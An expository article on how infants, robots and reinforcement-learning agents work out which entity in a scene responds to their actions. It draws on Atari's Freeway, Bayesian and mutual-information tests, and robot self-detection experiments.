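# How a Learning Agent Finds Out Which Entity It Controls

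## What it means for an agent to control an entity

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as an infant, a robot, or a program playing a video game. When several things in a scene move, the agent may not know which of them moves because of its actions. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how infants work this out, and roboticists and AI researchers later took up the same problem for machines. In this problem, the *avatar* is the entity in the scene that responds directly to the agent's actions, and a *distractor* is anything that changes for other reasons.

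*Freeway*, a 1981 game for the Atari 2600 console, is a very clear example. The player moves a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and scores a point each time it reaches the top of the screen. According to the Farama Foundation's *Freeway* page, which documents the version that researchers use, a program receives a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels and has three actions: up, down and *no-op*, which does nothing. The chicken and the cars are all moving patches of pixels, and nothing in the image marks one of them as the player's. Knowing what a chicken looks like would not be enough to identify the right patch, because the screen shows two chickens. The original manual, which the online archive MOCAGH hosts, assigns the left joystick to the left chicken and the right joystick to the right one, so a program with a single joystick can move only one of them.

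### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$, the agent receives an observation and picks an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ and returns a numerical reward. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to find a policy that maximizes total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

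Freeway's state is everything the console needs to compute the next frame: the height of the chicken, the position and speed of each car, the clock, and the score. The observation is only the picture. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012) note in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games* that a single Atari picture does not usually contain the whole state. For instance, a still frame does not show how fast a car is going.

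The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ describe how the environment responds. They are probabilities because the same action in the same state can have different results. The current research version of Freeway, for example, repeats the player's previous action in place of the new one with probability 0.25. A program therefore learns little from pressing "up" once and seeing its chicken stand still.

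### Control as a difference between actions

Write the state as a list of variables $S_1, \dots, S_N$, such as the chicken's height or the position of the third car. The agent controls variable $S_j$ in state $s$ if at least two of the actions available there lead to different distributions over its next value $S'_j$:

$$\exists\, a, a' : \quad P(S'_j \mid s, a) \neq P(S'_j \mid s, a').$$

In a simplified Freeway, the chicken moves one row per step. Suppose it has just been standing still in the middle of the road. After "up", it moves one row higher with probability 0.75 and stays in the same row with probability 0.25. After the no-op, it always stays in the same row. These distributions differ, so the agent controls the chicken's height. The third car moves the same distance after either action, so the agent does not control it.

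Bellemare and colleagues gave a definition of this form for single pixels. The pixels whose next colour depends on the agent's action make up the *contingent region* of the image. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, gave one for whole objects in front of a robot arm. They draw a causal graph with an arrow from the action to every variable that depends on it in the current state, and call the agent "in control" of those variables.

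Under this definition, an agent can influence an entity even when its action leaves the entity unchanged. Suppose that a robot arm is right beside a cup and moves away, and the cup stays where it was. Seitzer and colleagues accept that the arm influences the cup, although most people would say it did nothing. Another action would have knocked the cup over, so one has to know the action to predict where the cup will be. On their account, control depends on the situation the agent is in and is the same whichever of the available actions it takes.

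The definition compares actions with each other rather than always with a no-op (an action that amounts to doing nothing), because some agents don't have one. Where a no-op exists, as in Freeway, it is a convenient baseline.

The definition is also weak, since it requires only that the action make some difference to the entity, not that the agent be able to steer it. Someone who kicks a pile of leaves controls every leaf in this sense, though she could not put any of them where she wanted.

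### Control comes and goes

The definition includes the state $s$ because an agent can control an entity in some states and not in others. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018) notes that in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, actions have no effect while the character is in the middle of a jump. In Freeway, players lose control for a moment after a car hits their chicken, according to the game database Pixelated Arcade. At those moments the chicken fails the test just as the cars do, so an agent that ran its only experiment then would rule out its own avatar.

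An agent usually has no control over an object that it must first reach. A robot arm, for example, can move an object on a table only when it touches the object. *CAIMAN* (2025), a study of robots that must both walk and push things, likewise starts from the observation that a robot can influence an object only from nearby. A single causal graph covering all possible states has arrows between nearly all things, because any two might collide. The graph for one particular moment has far fewer arrows. So "the agent controls the chicken" is shorthand for something like "in most states, some action changes what the chicken does next".

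The answer also depends on how far ahead one looks. Put a box three cells to the right of a gripper that moves one cell per step. No action changes where the box will be one step from now. But if the gripper goes right three times in a row, the third step pushes the box, and if it goes left first and then right twice, the box has not moved by then. Looking three steps ahead, the first action does make a difference. (To say this properly one has to fix what the agent does in between; here it goes right both times.)

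*Mega-Reward* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2019) calls the one-step kind *direct control* and the delayed kind *latent control*. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a bar to break bricks, the bar is under direct control, and the ball comes under latent control once the player has learned to block it. In DemonAttack the chain is longer, from the gun to the bullet to the enemy. Latent control is hard to detect largely because nobody tells the agent how many steps such a chain takes. It seems to be hard for people too at first. In the infant studies tabulated in the review *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, seven-month-olds pull a cloth to bring an object within reach, yet even in their second year some children cannot pick the right string to pull for a toy.

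Over a long enough horizon, the ball, the bricks and the score in Breakout all correctly count as controlled, but this doesn't help identify the bar. The definition of an avatar therefore includes the word "directly". Freeway's cars and clock are not controlled at any horizon, because they run the same way whatever the player does. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) uses the standard names for this division: the *endogenous* part of the state is the part that the agent's actions can affect, and the *exogenous* part evolves regardless of them.

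### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who write about "finding what the agent controls" may be asking which pixels respond to the agent's actions, which object responds, which state variables the agent can influence, or which body is its own. A method can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

Pixels are the most literal things an agent can control, but the pixels it controls do not line up with objects. If a plain white chicken can move by one pixel, the pixels at its upper and lower edges depend on the action, but those in its middle will be white either way, so they don't count as controlled. Some pixels of bare road do count, because the chicken might be there next. Bellemare and colleagues note that bullets and missiles away from the avatar also respond to actions, so the controlled pixels need not form one patch. To locate the avatar from these pixels,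 they had to assume that it exists, that the effects of actions cluster around it, and that it moves smoothly.

Asking which *object* responds to the agent's actions requires first dividing the scene into objects and tracking each one from frame to frame. For Freeway, the answer is then "the left chicken", which is still coarse because the agent can only move the chicken up and down. It controls the chicken's vertical position but not its horizontal one. Asking which state variables respond captures this distinction. It also covers quantities that are not objects, such as the score, and others that a single frame does not show.

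An entity can respond to an agent's actions without being part of its body, as a cursor responds to the hand that moves the mouse. One proposal is that the body differs in how reliably it responds. In the Society for Research in Child Development's *Oral History Interview* (2004), the developmental psychologist John S. Watson described his view that infants first look for perfect contingencies, such as the one between a motor command and the movement of their own limb. At around three months, he thought, they turn to high but imperfect contingencies, which other people provide. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, tested a related idea by showing infants live video of their own legs. Reliability alone can't identify the body, however, because the legs on the screen moved exactly as the infant's own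 legs did but were a picture on a monitor. An entity can also be the agent's body despite responding unreliably, since Freeway's avatar fails to follow the agent's action a quarter of the time.

### Seeing an action and a change together

Suppose that a skilled player presses "up" only when the next lane is clear. In a recording of the game, the lane ahead is almost always empty after "up", while after the no-op there is often a car in it. Pressing "up" seems to clear the road, but the player was responding to the traffic. Comparing only moments at which the whole state was identical would remove the illusion, but an agent that sees pictures does not have the whole state, and in a continuous world, as Seitzer and colleagues observe, it meets each exact state only once. The alternative is an *intervention*, an action that the agent chooses independently of the state of the scene, for example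 by rolling a die. Because the roll does not depend on the traffic, if the lane is still clear more often after "up" than after the no-op, over enough rolls, then pressing "up" affects whether the lane is clear. Seitzer and colleagues also prove that, for a given state, any policy that gives every available action some chance will show a dependence if one exists, so the exact probabilities do not matter much.

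Psychologists draw a similar distinction between *contiguity* and *contingency*. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) defines contiguity as the probability of the outcome given the act. Contingency compares that probability with the probability of the outcome without the act, and the animal has control when the two differ. A car in Freeway moves after every press of "up", so its contiguity is perfect, but it is equally certain to move when nothing is pressed, so the agent does not control it.

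Seligman and Maier's classic experiment with dogs shows that observing events reveals little of whether an agent controls them. Dogs in one group could end each electric shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with one in the first and received physically identical shocks at the same times, whatever it did. Later, in a new apparatus, the first group learned to escape shocks and the second failed to. Their behaviour differed because only the first group could have changed the earlier shocks by acting differently.

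### From the crib to the Atari

The idea comes from infant research. Watson had been showing babies a card with an upright face on one side and the same face upside down on the other. When he swapped the sides, they looked first where the upright face had been, so he could tell they were learning its location. This led him to ask how a child discovers that it has control in the world. Watson (1966), in *The Development and Generalization of "Contingency Awareness" in Early Infancy*, asked readers to imagine a creature that can experience rewards but has no behaviour that produces them. In a favourable environment it would survive, but it would learn nothing about how to produce rewards. He came to think that young infants are in a similar position, because their brains can analyse their control over the world but their bodies are too clumsy to exercise much.

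Watson later proposed a mechanism, which he summarised in the SRCD interview. The infant tracks two conditional probabilities within a short time window: the forward probability that the effect follows the act, and the backward probability that the act came before the effect. The forward probability alone can mislead. In Freeway, the probability that a car moves after "up" is 1, but the probability that "up" came before a car's movement is only as high as the player's general rate of pressing "up". Watson admitted that there was little empirical support for infants doing this.

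Experiments show what infants do more clearly than what they know. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* recounts a later experiment of Watson's in which two-month-olds could set off a toy above the crib by moving their heads. They moved their heads more, and they smiled and cooed at the toy. Infants whose toy moved independently of them did neither. The first group may still not have understood that they controlled the toy. *Making the World Behave*, a review of such experiments, cites computer simulations in which plain reinforcement learning produces the same increase in movement without any representation of cause and effect. Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Infants in Control*, likewise object that responding to a contingency is weaker evidence than showing flexible control. The same doubt applies to machines, since an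 agent can learn to play Freeway well without representing the chicken as the thing it controls.

Roboticists drew on the infant work because a robot that has to learn about its own body is in a similar position. In Atari research, Bellemare and colleagues explicitly borrowed the term "contingency awareness", and Choi and colleagues trace it to Watson's 1966 paper.

### What the agent gains

Exploration is the benefit that Atari researchers mention most. An agent that seeks out new things needs a way to tell what is new. If each of ten cars could be in any of 20 places, there would be about ten trillion arrangements of traffic, and an agent that counted every unfamiliar picture as a discovery could keep making discoveries without leaving the kerb. The chicken might have only 20 different heights on the screen, and counting those instead gives the agent a reason to cross the road. Lintunen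 and Machado describe a similar problem for agents that learn skills by rewarding themselves for changes in what they observe. If a clock is counting down, a skill that does nothing still earns the reward.

Knowledge of the avatar should also carry over to new situations, because "up" moves the chicken the same way even when the traffic pattern changes. This knowledge also reduces the computation needed for planning. When the agent compares two courses of action, only the things its actions affect can differ, so it can predict the traffic once and use that prediction for both.

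The agent still has to predict the traffic, because the cars knock the chicken back when they hit it. An agent that discarded everything it doesn't control would walk into them. Lintunen and Machado avoid this by using the controllable features only to discover skills. The part of their agent that pursues the game's reward receives a separate view of the screen that includes the traffic and the timer.

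## Random actions as experiments, and what they cannot settle

An agent can look for its avatar by pressing keys at random and watching which entity moves in the matching direction. For example, suppose four identical squares, A, B, C and D, are on a large open grid. At each step, every square moves one cell up, down, left or right. One follows the agent's four direction keys, and the other three are distractors that pick a direction uniformly at random. The agent knows which direction each key stands for, but not which square the keys move.

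Suppose it presses "right". A square that went anywhere else is not the avatar. Each distractor had a 1/4 chance of going right by luck, so on average 0.75 of the three remain as false candidates. Every further press leaves a quarter of those, and after $n$ presses the expected number is

$$3\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^n,$$

which gives 0.75, 0.19 and 0.05 for the first three presses. After the third, the avatar is the only candidate left about 95% of the time. Larger crowds cost surprisingly little, since a fourfold increase in distractors takes only one more press to offset. With a thousand of them, eight presses would do.

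Stoytchev (2011), in *Self-detection in robots*, ran a physical version of this experiment. A robot arm with six coloured markers moved to 500 random poses over about 45 minutes. Stoytchev pasted a second arm into the video from another session, so that it moved independently beside the first. The robot's markers began to move about one second after a command, and Stoytchev counted a movement as a response if its delay was within 25% of that time, a window half a second wide. A new command came roughly every five seconds, so an unrelated movement should land in the window about one time in ten. The share of movements that landed in it was 0.10 to 0.12 for the second arm's markers, close to chance, and above 0.90 for the robot's own.

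### When the avatar slips

If the avatar sometimes moves the wrong way, the agent shouldn't rule out a square for one mistake. An avatar that goes the wrong way on 10% of presses gets through ten presses without a mistake only 35% of the time, so under that rule the agent would usually discard its own avatar.

Bayes' rule lets the agent lower a square's probability without discarding it. After each press, the agent multiplies each square's probability by

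$$\frac{P(\text{movement} \mid \text{key, square is the avatar})}{P(\text{movement} \mid \text{square is a distractor})}$$

and then rescales the four results so that they add up to 1. For a square that went the right way the factor is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. For one that went a particular wrong way it is 0.033/0.25 = 0.13. Here is a run in which A is the avatar and slips on the third press:

| Key | A, B, C, D moved | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | P(D) |
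|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| right | right, right, up, left | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| up | up, left, up, down | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| left | down, left, up, right | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| down | down, right, left, up | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.001 | <0.001 |

The slip undoes most of what the agent had learned, because one mismatch cancels about one and a half matches. But A is still a candidate, and one more press makes it the leading one again.

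This calculation assumes that one of the four squares is the avatar. If the real avatar is off the screen, the agent will settle on whichever distractor has best matched the actions by chance. Adding a fifth hypothesis, "none of these", whose factor is always 1, fixes this.

In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) had a humanoid robot called Nico sweep its arm to a random position about every five seconds. For each object in the camera image, Nico's program compared three explanations: the object was inanimate, the robot's own arm, or a person. In the program's model, an inanimate object appears to move now and then, for reasons unrelated to the robot. The robot's arm moves with one probability when its motors are running and another when they aren't. A person follows the same rules as the robot, except that the program has to infer when the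 person's "motors" are running because it can't observe them. The starting probabilities were 0.8 for inanimate and 0.1 each for self and person.

The program learned its other numbers from four minutes of watching the arm, in a lab with light fixtures in view and students passing in the hall. The arm appeared to move in about 73% of the frames in which the motors ran and 11% of the frames in which they didn't, while inanimate objects moved in 2%. So one frame of movement with the motors running multiplies the odds of "self" against "inanimate" by about 36. It is much weaker evidence against a person, because people also keep moving once they have started. The evidence against a person comes mainly from the timing of starts and stops, because a person's seldom coincide with the robot's. In all 20 repetitions the program correctly labelled an experimenter, who sat still, drank water or juggled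 at different times. It also classified the arm's reflection in a mirror as "self" after a single sweep, and whether that counts as a success depends on the question being asked.

### Keys with unknown meanings

Now suppose the agent doesn't know what the keys do. It presses one, and A goes up while B goes left. The key means "up" if A is the avatar and "left" if B is, so the agent has learned nothing about which square is the avatar. If it presses the same key again, an avatar that never slips repeats its movement, while each distractor does so only a quarter of the time. For such an avatar, $n$ presses of one unknown key give as much evidence as $n-1$ presses of a known one.

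Slips change this only slightly. The agent averages over the four directions the key might mean, so the factor for a first press is $\frac14(3.6) + \frac34(0.133) = 1$ whichever way the square moved. On the second press, averaging again gives a factor of 3.25 for a square that repeats its movement and 0.25 for one that doesn't.

An agent that knows its four keys do four different things also learns a little from trying a new key, since its avatar cannot move the same way for two different keys. It learns more from repeating a key, because a distractor happens to move in four different directions over one press of each key 9% of the time, but in the same direction over four presses of one key less than 2% of the time.

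### The same test in bits

Mutual information measures how much the key $K$ reveals about a square's movement $M$, with no need to know what any key means:

$$I(K;M) = \sum_{k,m} p(k,m)\,\log_2 \frac{p(k,m)}{p(k)\,p(m)}.$$

If the agent presses the four keys equally often, a perfectly obedient square scores 2 bits, because the key picks out one of four equally likely movements. A distractor scores 0. The avatar that slips 10% of the time scores 1.37 bits, which is also the average amount by which each press raises the base-2 logarithm of its Bayesian factor. The two methods are measuring the same evidence. (Seitzer and colleagues' *causal action influence* is this quantity computed separately for each state.)

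Kemp and Edsinger (2006), in *What Can I Control?*, used mutual information to let a humanoid robot find its own hand while a person waved and held up objects in front of it. Their software cut moving patches out of the camera image and grouped them by colour. It then computed how much information, in bits, the pose of the robot's arm gave about each group's position in the image. After less than two minutes of interaction, the highest-scoring group consisted mainly of pictures of the robot's hand.

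In *Morphology-Agnostic Visual Robotic Control*, Yang, Jayaraman and colleagues (2019) applied the test to individual points in the image. Their robot made 100 small random movements in about 20 seconds, and their program scored each tracked point by the mutual information between the command and the point's displacement. They also made a video of two arms side by side, both moving at random. With this same video, the program picked the left arm when it received the left arm's commands and the right arm when it received the right arm's. A simpler program that looked for whatever moved most gave the same answer both times.

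These scores are estimates, and they come out too high when the record is short. Suppose the agent has pressed each of its four keys exactly once. Each key then has only one recorded movement, so the key perfectly predicts the movement in the record, for distractors as well as for the avatar. A distractor's score calculated from the observed frequencies averages 1.32 bits, when the true figure is 0. About one distractor in eleven moves in four different directions by chance and scores the full 2 bits. With more presses, the excess shrinks to roughly $6.5/n$ bits after $n$ presses, or 0.3 after 20. To check a score, one can shuffle the list of keys relative to the movements, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. If the movements really depend on the keys, the original score should be well above the shuffled scores. Stoytchev's scores had a related problem. They fluctuated for the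 first five minutes because the counts were small, and a single noisy reading could turn 1/2 into 1/3.

The more candidates the agent tests at once, the more distractors will pass by chance. If each distractor has a 5% chance of passing and the agent tracks a thousand of them, it should expect about fifty false avatars. To compensate, the agent has to either raise the threshold as the number of candidates grows or press more keys. In a real image the thousand points aren't independent either, so a single leaf whose motion happens to match the key presses can contribute dozens of false avatars. When Yang and colleagues lowered their threshold to include more of the robot's body, the share of selected points that were on the body fell quickly. Discarding points that had barely moved helped a good deal.

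### Why the presses should be random

Suppose the agent always presses "right" and B, a distractor, drifts steadily to the right. B matches every press, which is more often than the avatar does, because the avatar sometimes slips. Using mutual information avoids mistaking B for the avatar, but it does not identify the avatar either, because a key that never varies carries no information and every square scores 0. The earlier advice to keep repeating an unknown key was therefore safe only because the distractors moved at random. If one might be drifting, the agent has to switch between at least two keys.

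Varying the keys doesn't help if the agent varies them in response to the scene, as the skilled Freeway player did. If B patrols in a loop, going right, down, left and up, and the agent tries to keep pace beside it, B scores 2 bits and the real avatar only 1.37. If the agent instead picks each key uniformly at random, B's move matches the key a quarter of the time, whatever its route.

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a similar effect in trained agents, called *policy confounding*. In its maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of that colour at the far end. A trained agent takes one path after green and another after purple, so it can infer the signal from its location and no longer needs to remember it. When a patch of ice pushed trained agents off their usual path, they could no longer choose the right goal. An agent acting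 at random could not infer the signal from its location, so it would need to know both the signal and its location to predict the reward. For the same reason, an agent that is still looking for its avatar should be wary of correlations created by its own trained behaviour.

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, reach a related conclusion about programs that learn from video without a record of the player's actions. A *latent action model* compresses the change between two frames into a short code meant to correspond to the action. In a simplified linear version, they found that the more predictably the player acts, the less information the code contains about the actions. If the scene already determines what the player will do, the model can predict the next frame from the scene without the code. They suggest adding exploratory recordings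 to expert ones.

The code also captures whatever varies most. In a simulation where other agents' movements were twice as large as the player's, the model encoded the other agents' movements first. Supplying the true action for 1% of the data corrected this. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) lists other remedies in use, including language descriptions and extra camera views. An agent that presses its own keys has a large advantage over a spectator because it has the true action for every frame.

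### Better experiments and their price

Some presses are worth more than others. Say that only A and B are left, and the agent knows that whichever is the distractor will drift right. Pressing "right" is useless, because both squares will go right in any case. Any other key settles the question. In general, the agent can work out how uncertain it expects to be after each possible press and choose the key with the largest expected reduction:

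$$\text{gain}(k) = H(\text{avatar}) - \mathbb{E}_{m}\big[H(\text{avatar} \mid k, m)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits, and the average runs over the movements $m$ that might follow. In the example with drift, "right" gains 0 bits and the other keys gain 1. In the original puzzle, with known keys and purely random distractors, all four keys are equally good and there is nothing to choose. People seem to be good at puzzles of this general kind, since *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) found players nearly optimal at identifying themselves among several candidates.

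Unlike choosing keys at random, however, this calculation requires a model of how the distractors move. An agent that mistakes B's patrol for random movement may choose keys that happen to match it, which brings back the false correlation. A reasonable compromise is to exclude the keys that can't help the agent distinguish the candidates and choose at random among the rest.

Random action can also be slow or dangerous. Pressing four random keys next to a cliff could send the agent over the edge, however informative the result. After 100 random steps on an open grid, a square is typically about ten cells from where it began, so an agent that explores only in this way may never reach the distant switch that would show it can turn on a lamp. Yang and colleagues had their robot make small movements so that a given command would have nearly the same effect each time, which presumably also kept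 the arm safe. An agent can also act sensibly most of the time, choose at random on every tenth step, and count only those steps as experiments, but eight experiments then take 80 steps. Neither method helps with a key that is too dangerous to press even once.

### Things that obey without being the avatar

Suppose there is a fifth square, E, that makes every move A makes at the same instant, slips included. The hypotheses that the agent controls A and that it controls E then predict the same movements, whichever keys it presses. Each observation multiplies the probabilities of both hypotheses by the same factor, so neither more data nor a better choice of keys can change the odds between them.

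If E is a reflection of A, going left whenever A goes right, an agent that knows what its keys do can rule E out within a few presses. An agent that doesn't know can't, since "this key moves me left" is as plausible as "this key moves me right". Yang and colleagues note that mutual information stays the same under any smooth, invertible transformation of the movement. All the points on a rigid link of a robot arm therefore tie, even though the tip moves much further than the base. The team broke such ties by adding a little noise to the measured displacements, which hides small movements first and so favours the tip.

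Stoytchev tried a live copy by showing his robot its own arm in real time on a television. His program classified five of the six markers on the screen as "self". It missed the sixth only because the marker's on-screen colour was too close to that of the wall behind it. He counted this as a success, and for some purposes it is, because a robot could use such a picture to guide its hand to an object it can't see directly.

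To tell the original from the copy, the agent has to interfere with the squares themselves. A wall in front of A stops both squares, but if E is only a shadow, it passes through a wall placed in front of it. Similarly, covering a robot's arm makes its reflection vanish, but covering the mirror leaves the arm where it was. A robot can also use touch. In *Yielding self-perception in robots through sensorimotor contingencies*, Lanillos, Dean-Leon and Cheng combine vision with touch and proprioception (the body's sense of its own joint positions) to separate sources inside the body from those outside it. But if some walls stop E and not A, then the keys move two avatars, and it's not clear that there is anything more to find out about which one is really the agent's.

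A *delayed follower* repeats each of the avatar's movements a moment later. An agent that knows its own delay can easily detect one by pressing random keys. A square that copies the avatar one step late matches the current key only a quarter of the time, and matches the previous key about as often as the avatar did. If the agent held each key down for ten steps, the follower would match the current key nearly all the time. Detecting the follower is harder when the agent has to learn its delay from the same scene. Stoytchev had a second arm mimic the first 0.66 seconds late. The measured delays formed two peaks, at about 1 and 1.7 seconds, and his program settled on 1.36 seconds, which was wrong for both arms. When he gave it the correct delay, the mimic became the easiest of his distractors to reject. Choosing the earlier peak would also have worked here, since a follower can't move before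 the thing it follows. He chose not to do this, partly because animals that learn several delays tend to learn the average, and partly because prolonged mimicry hardly ever happens in nature.

A *held tool* moves with the hand and scores as part of the body. Yang and colleagues wanted this result, because a robot that is writing needs to control the tip of the pencil. In their tests, the best-scoring points usually lay on whatever the gripper was holding, close to the tip. If the agent needs to know where its body ends, it can open the gripper and press more keys, because the hand will still respond but the pencil won't.

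In many games the picture scrolls. The camera follows the avatar, which stays in the middle of the screen while the scenery slides left whenever the player presses "right". The scenery then scores up to 2 bits and the avatar scores 0. This is worse than a tie, because more data only makes the agent more certain of the wrong answer. Measuring movement relative to the background fixes this. Kemp and Edsinger fitted a single motion to the whole image and gave weight only to edges that moved differently. They expected this to work while the robot turned its head, though they had tested it only with the head still. A shaking camera is a much milder problem, because the shaking is unrelated to the commands and so only adds noise. Yang and colleagues could still find the end of the arm in video from a handheld camera. In a first-person game, subtracting the background may leave nothing, in which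 case the agent controls a point of view.

*Scores, lights and health bars* also respond to actions. *Did I Do That?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) uses small games in which the agent pushes boxes, switches on distant lights by pressing buttons, or loses health if it doesn't move away from a bomb. Unlike the avatar, these things respond to actions through the avatar. A light comes on only when the avatar is at the right button, and once we know where the avatar went, knowing which key was pressed doesn't help predict the light. A picture of the joystick in the corner of the screen, showing which way the player is pushing, would be harder to tell from the avatar. It would score a full 2 bits at every step, with no avatar needed in between. But it has no position in the game world, and no wall there would stop it.

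### When control passes to another entity

Suppose the agent has pressed 20 keys and is sure that A is its avatar, and the game then switches control to B. Each press had multiplied the odds of A over B by about 8.5 on average, so they now stand at around $2^{62}$ to 1. Each new press reduces the odds at the same rate. An agent that never forgets old evidence therefore needs about as many presses to bring B level with A as it made before the switch. That is about 20 here, but it would be about 1,000 if the switch had come after 1,000 presses.

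One way around this is to use only recent evidence. Stoytchev observed that his scores settled after about five minutes, and suggested computing them over a running window instead of the whole record. With a window of ten presses, B overtakes A about five presses after the handover. Alternatively, the agent can fade old evidence gradually. If it shrinks the accumulated log-odds by 10% before each new press, for example, B takes about seven presses to overtake A. Both methods leave the agent permanently less certain than it could be if control never changed hands.

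If the agent has some idea of how often handovers happen, it can do better by building them into the Bayesian update. Before each press, it moves a little of each square's probability, say 1%, to the other three. B's probability then never falls below about 0.003, however reliably A has followed the presses. Two presses that B follows and the others don't are enough to raise B's probability from there to about 0.7. But the agent will wrongly switch if A fails to follow two presses in a row while some distractor happens to match both, which should happen about once in 570 presses.

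The agent can also watch only A and start a new search when A fails three times in a row. With a 10% slip rate, three failures in a row happen by accident about once in 1,100 presses. After a real handover, they take five or six presses on average to appear, and the agent still has to find the new avatar. It should go back to rolling the die for that search, because by then it has probably been choosing its presses with a purpose.

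Three failures in a row don't prove that the agent now controls something else, since the avatar may only be in mid-jump, as in Montezuma's Revenge. If no other square has started responding to the keys, "none of these" is the better explanation, and the agent should keep what it knew about A until the keys work again. Otherwise it will have to find its avatar again after every jump. That would not matter much if finding it were quick, as it was for Nico's program, which often lost track of the arm when it left the camera's view, treated it as a new object when it came back, and soon classified it as "self" again.

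## Robots that find their own body by timing and by matching joint signals to images

Unlike a bystander, a robot has a record of when it sent each command to its motors, and sensors that measure its joint angles. Some robots search the camera image for whatever starts to move at the expected time after a command. Others search for the body whose posture matches their joint angles. Both approaches follow experiments with infants.

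Bahrick and Watson sat 20 five-month-olds in front of two screens for four minutes. One screen showed live video of the infant's own legs in bright yellow booties, and the other showed a recording of another infant's legs, made in the same seat. The infants spent 65% of their looking time on the other infant's legs. Because they could have glanced down and compared the screens with their own legs, Bahrick and Watson repeated the experiment with 20 more infants, whose legs were hidden under a tray and a large bib. These infants spent 66% of their looking time on the other infant's legs, so they must have been comparing the picture with what they felt their legs doing. Three-month-olds showed no overall preference, though individually they divided their attention more unevenly than the five-month-olds did. Bahrick and Watson suggest that infants may be moving at this age from an interest in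 themselves to an interest in other people.

In that experiment, the other infant's legs moved at the wrong times as well as in the wrong directions. Rochat and Morgan (1995), in *Spatial determinants in the perception of self-produced leg movements*, varied only the spatial arrangement. They showed 60 infants, aged three to five months, two live views of their own legs, so the timing matched the infant's movements on both screens. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, cite this experiment as evidence that infants detect a spatial match as well as a temporal one.

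### Learning the delay

Stoytchev describes a later experiment by Flom and Bahrick in which five-month-olds wore socks with luminous dots and the screen showed only the dots. The infants could still tell their own movements from another infant's. Similarly, Stoytchev's program tracked only six coloured markers on his robot's arm.

The program first had to learn how long the arm takes to respond. For each movement, it randomly chose which of three joints (shoulder, elbow and wrist) to move and the target angles for them, and recorded the time of the command. A camera on a tripod took 30 frames a second. A marker counted as moving if it had shifted by more than 1.5 pixels in the last tenth of a second. The program smoothed this signal over five frames so that one noisy frame would not count as a movement.

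Each time a marker began to move, the program added the time since the last command to a histogram with one bin for each thirtieth of a second. The arm's movements fell mostly in a few neighbouring bins, because they followed every command by about the same interval. Unrelated movements spread out over the roughly 150 bins between one command and the next. To filter out the unrelated movements, the program discarded every bin less than half as tall as the tallest and averaged the rest. With the arm alone in view, the estimated delay was 1.03 seconds in one session and 1.04 in another. It was 1.03 with a second, independent arm in view, and 1.04 with six markers on the wall behind the arm, some of which seemed to move when the arm passed in front of them. Most of the delay came from the arm's slow controller.

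The measured delays varied, so the program also needed a tolerance. Stoytchev could not get a good estimate of their standard deviation, the obvious choice, from the histogram. Distractors inflated it when he kept all the bins, and it came out too small when he discarded the bins with few delays. He instead used Weber's law, a finding from psychology. Applied to time, it holds that the error people and animals make in judging an interval grows in proportion to the interval. Estimates of this error for animals range from 10% to 30% of the interval, and Stoytchev chose 25%, which gave a window from 0.78 to 1.29 seconds after a command.

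To classify a marker, the program kept three counts: the commands $C$, the marker's movements $M$, and the movements $T$ that began inside the window. It labelled the marker "self" if both of these fractions were above 0.75:

$$\frac{T}{C} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{T}{M}.$$

These fractions are Watson's forward and backward probabilities. Stoytchev calls them the necessity and sufficiency indexes, but an earlier passage in the same paper swaps the two definitions, so the fractions are a safer guide than the names. Either probability can mislead on its own. The forward one did so with the cars in Freeway, and the backward one, $T/M$, would be perfect for a marker that moved only once in 45 minutes and happened to do so on time.

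The first fraction also failed for markers on the robot's own shoulder. The three joints can move in seven combinations, and only four of those include the shoulder, so these markers could move after at most about 57% of commands. Stoytchev therefore calculated $T/C$ separately for each combination and required at least one of the seven values to exceed 0.75. This gives each distractor seven chances to pass by luck, but the highest value for any marker on the second arm was 0.23. The program classified all 12 markers correctly in both the scene with two arms and the scene with markers on the wall.

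At first, three of the six markers on the television screen failed the test because the picture cut off part of the arm in many poses. The least visible marker appeared in only 62% of frames. Stoytchev then had the program ignore a command if the marker was visible for less than 80% of the time in which a response could have come. After that, only the marker with the bad colour still failed. He notes that the infant experiments had assumed that the legs were always in view.

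The delay is the only thing the program learns about the arm as a whole, and it never updates that delay, which could cause problems after a repair. If an engineer replaced the slow controller with one that responded in half a second, every arm movement would come too early for the window, and the robot would classify its whole body as "other".

### Other things that move on time

Michel, Gold and Scassellati had built a similar system in 2004, on a robot with a delay of about half a second. Stoytchev points out that it labelled individual pixels, so it could recognise the robot's body only while the body was moving. *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency* (Gold and Scassellati, 2005) describes how the method worked on Nico, the humanoid they later used for their Bayesian program. Nico moved its arm at random, and the program kept the middle 95% of the delays it measured.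 After about 20 measurements, this range hardly changed. The delay averaged 0.6 seconds, and the range was almost 0.4 seconds wide, mainly because the program detected motion unreliably. A small wrist movement might not show up in the image until well after it had begun.

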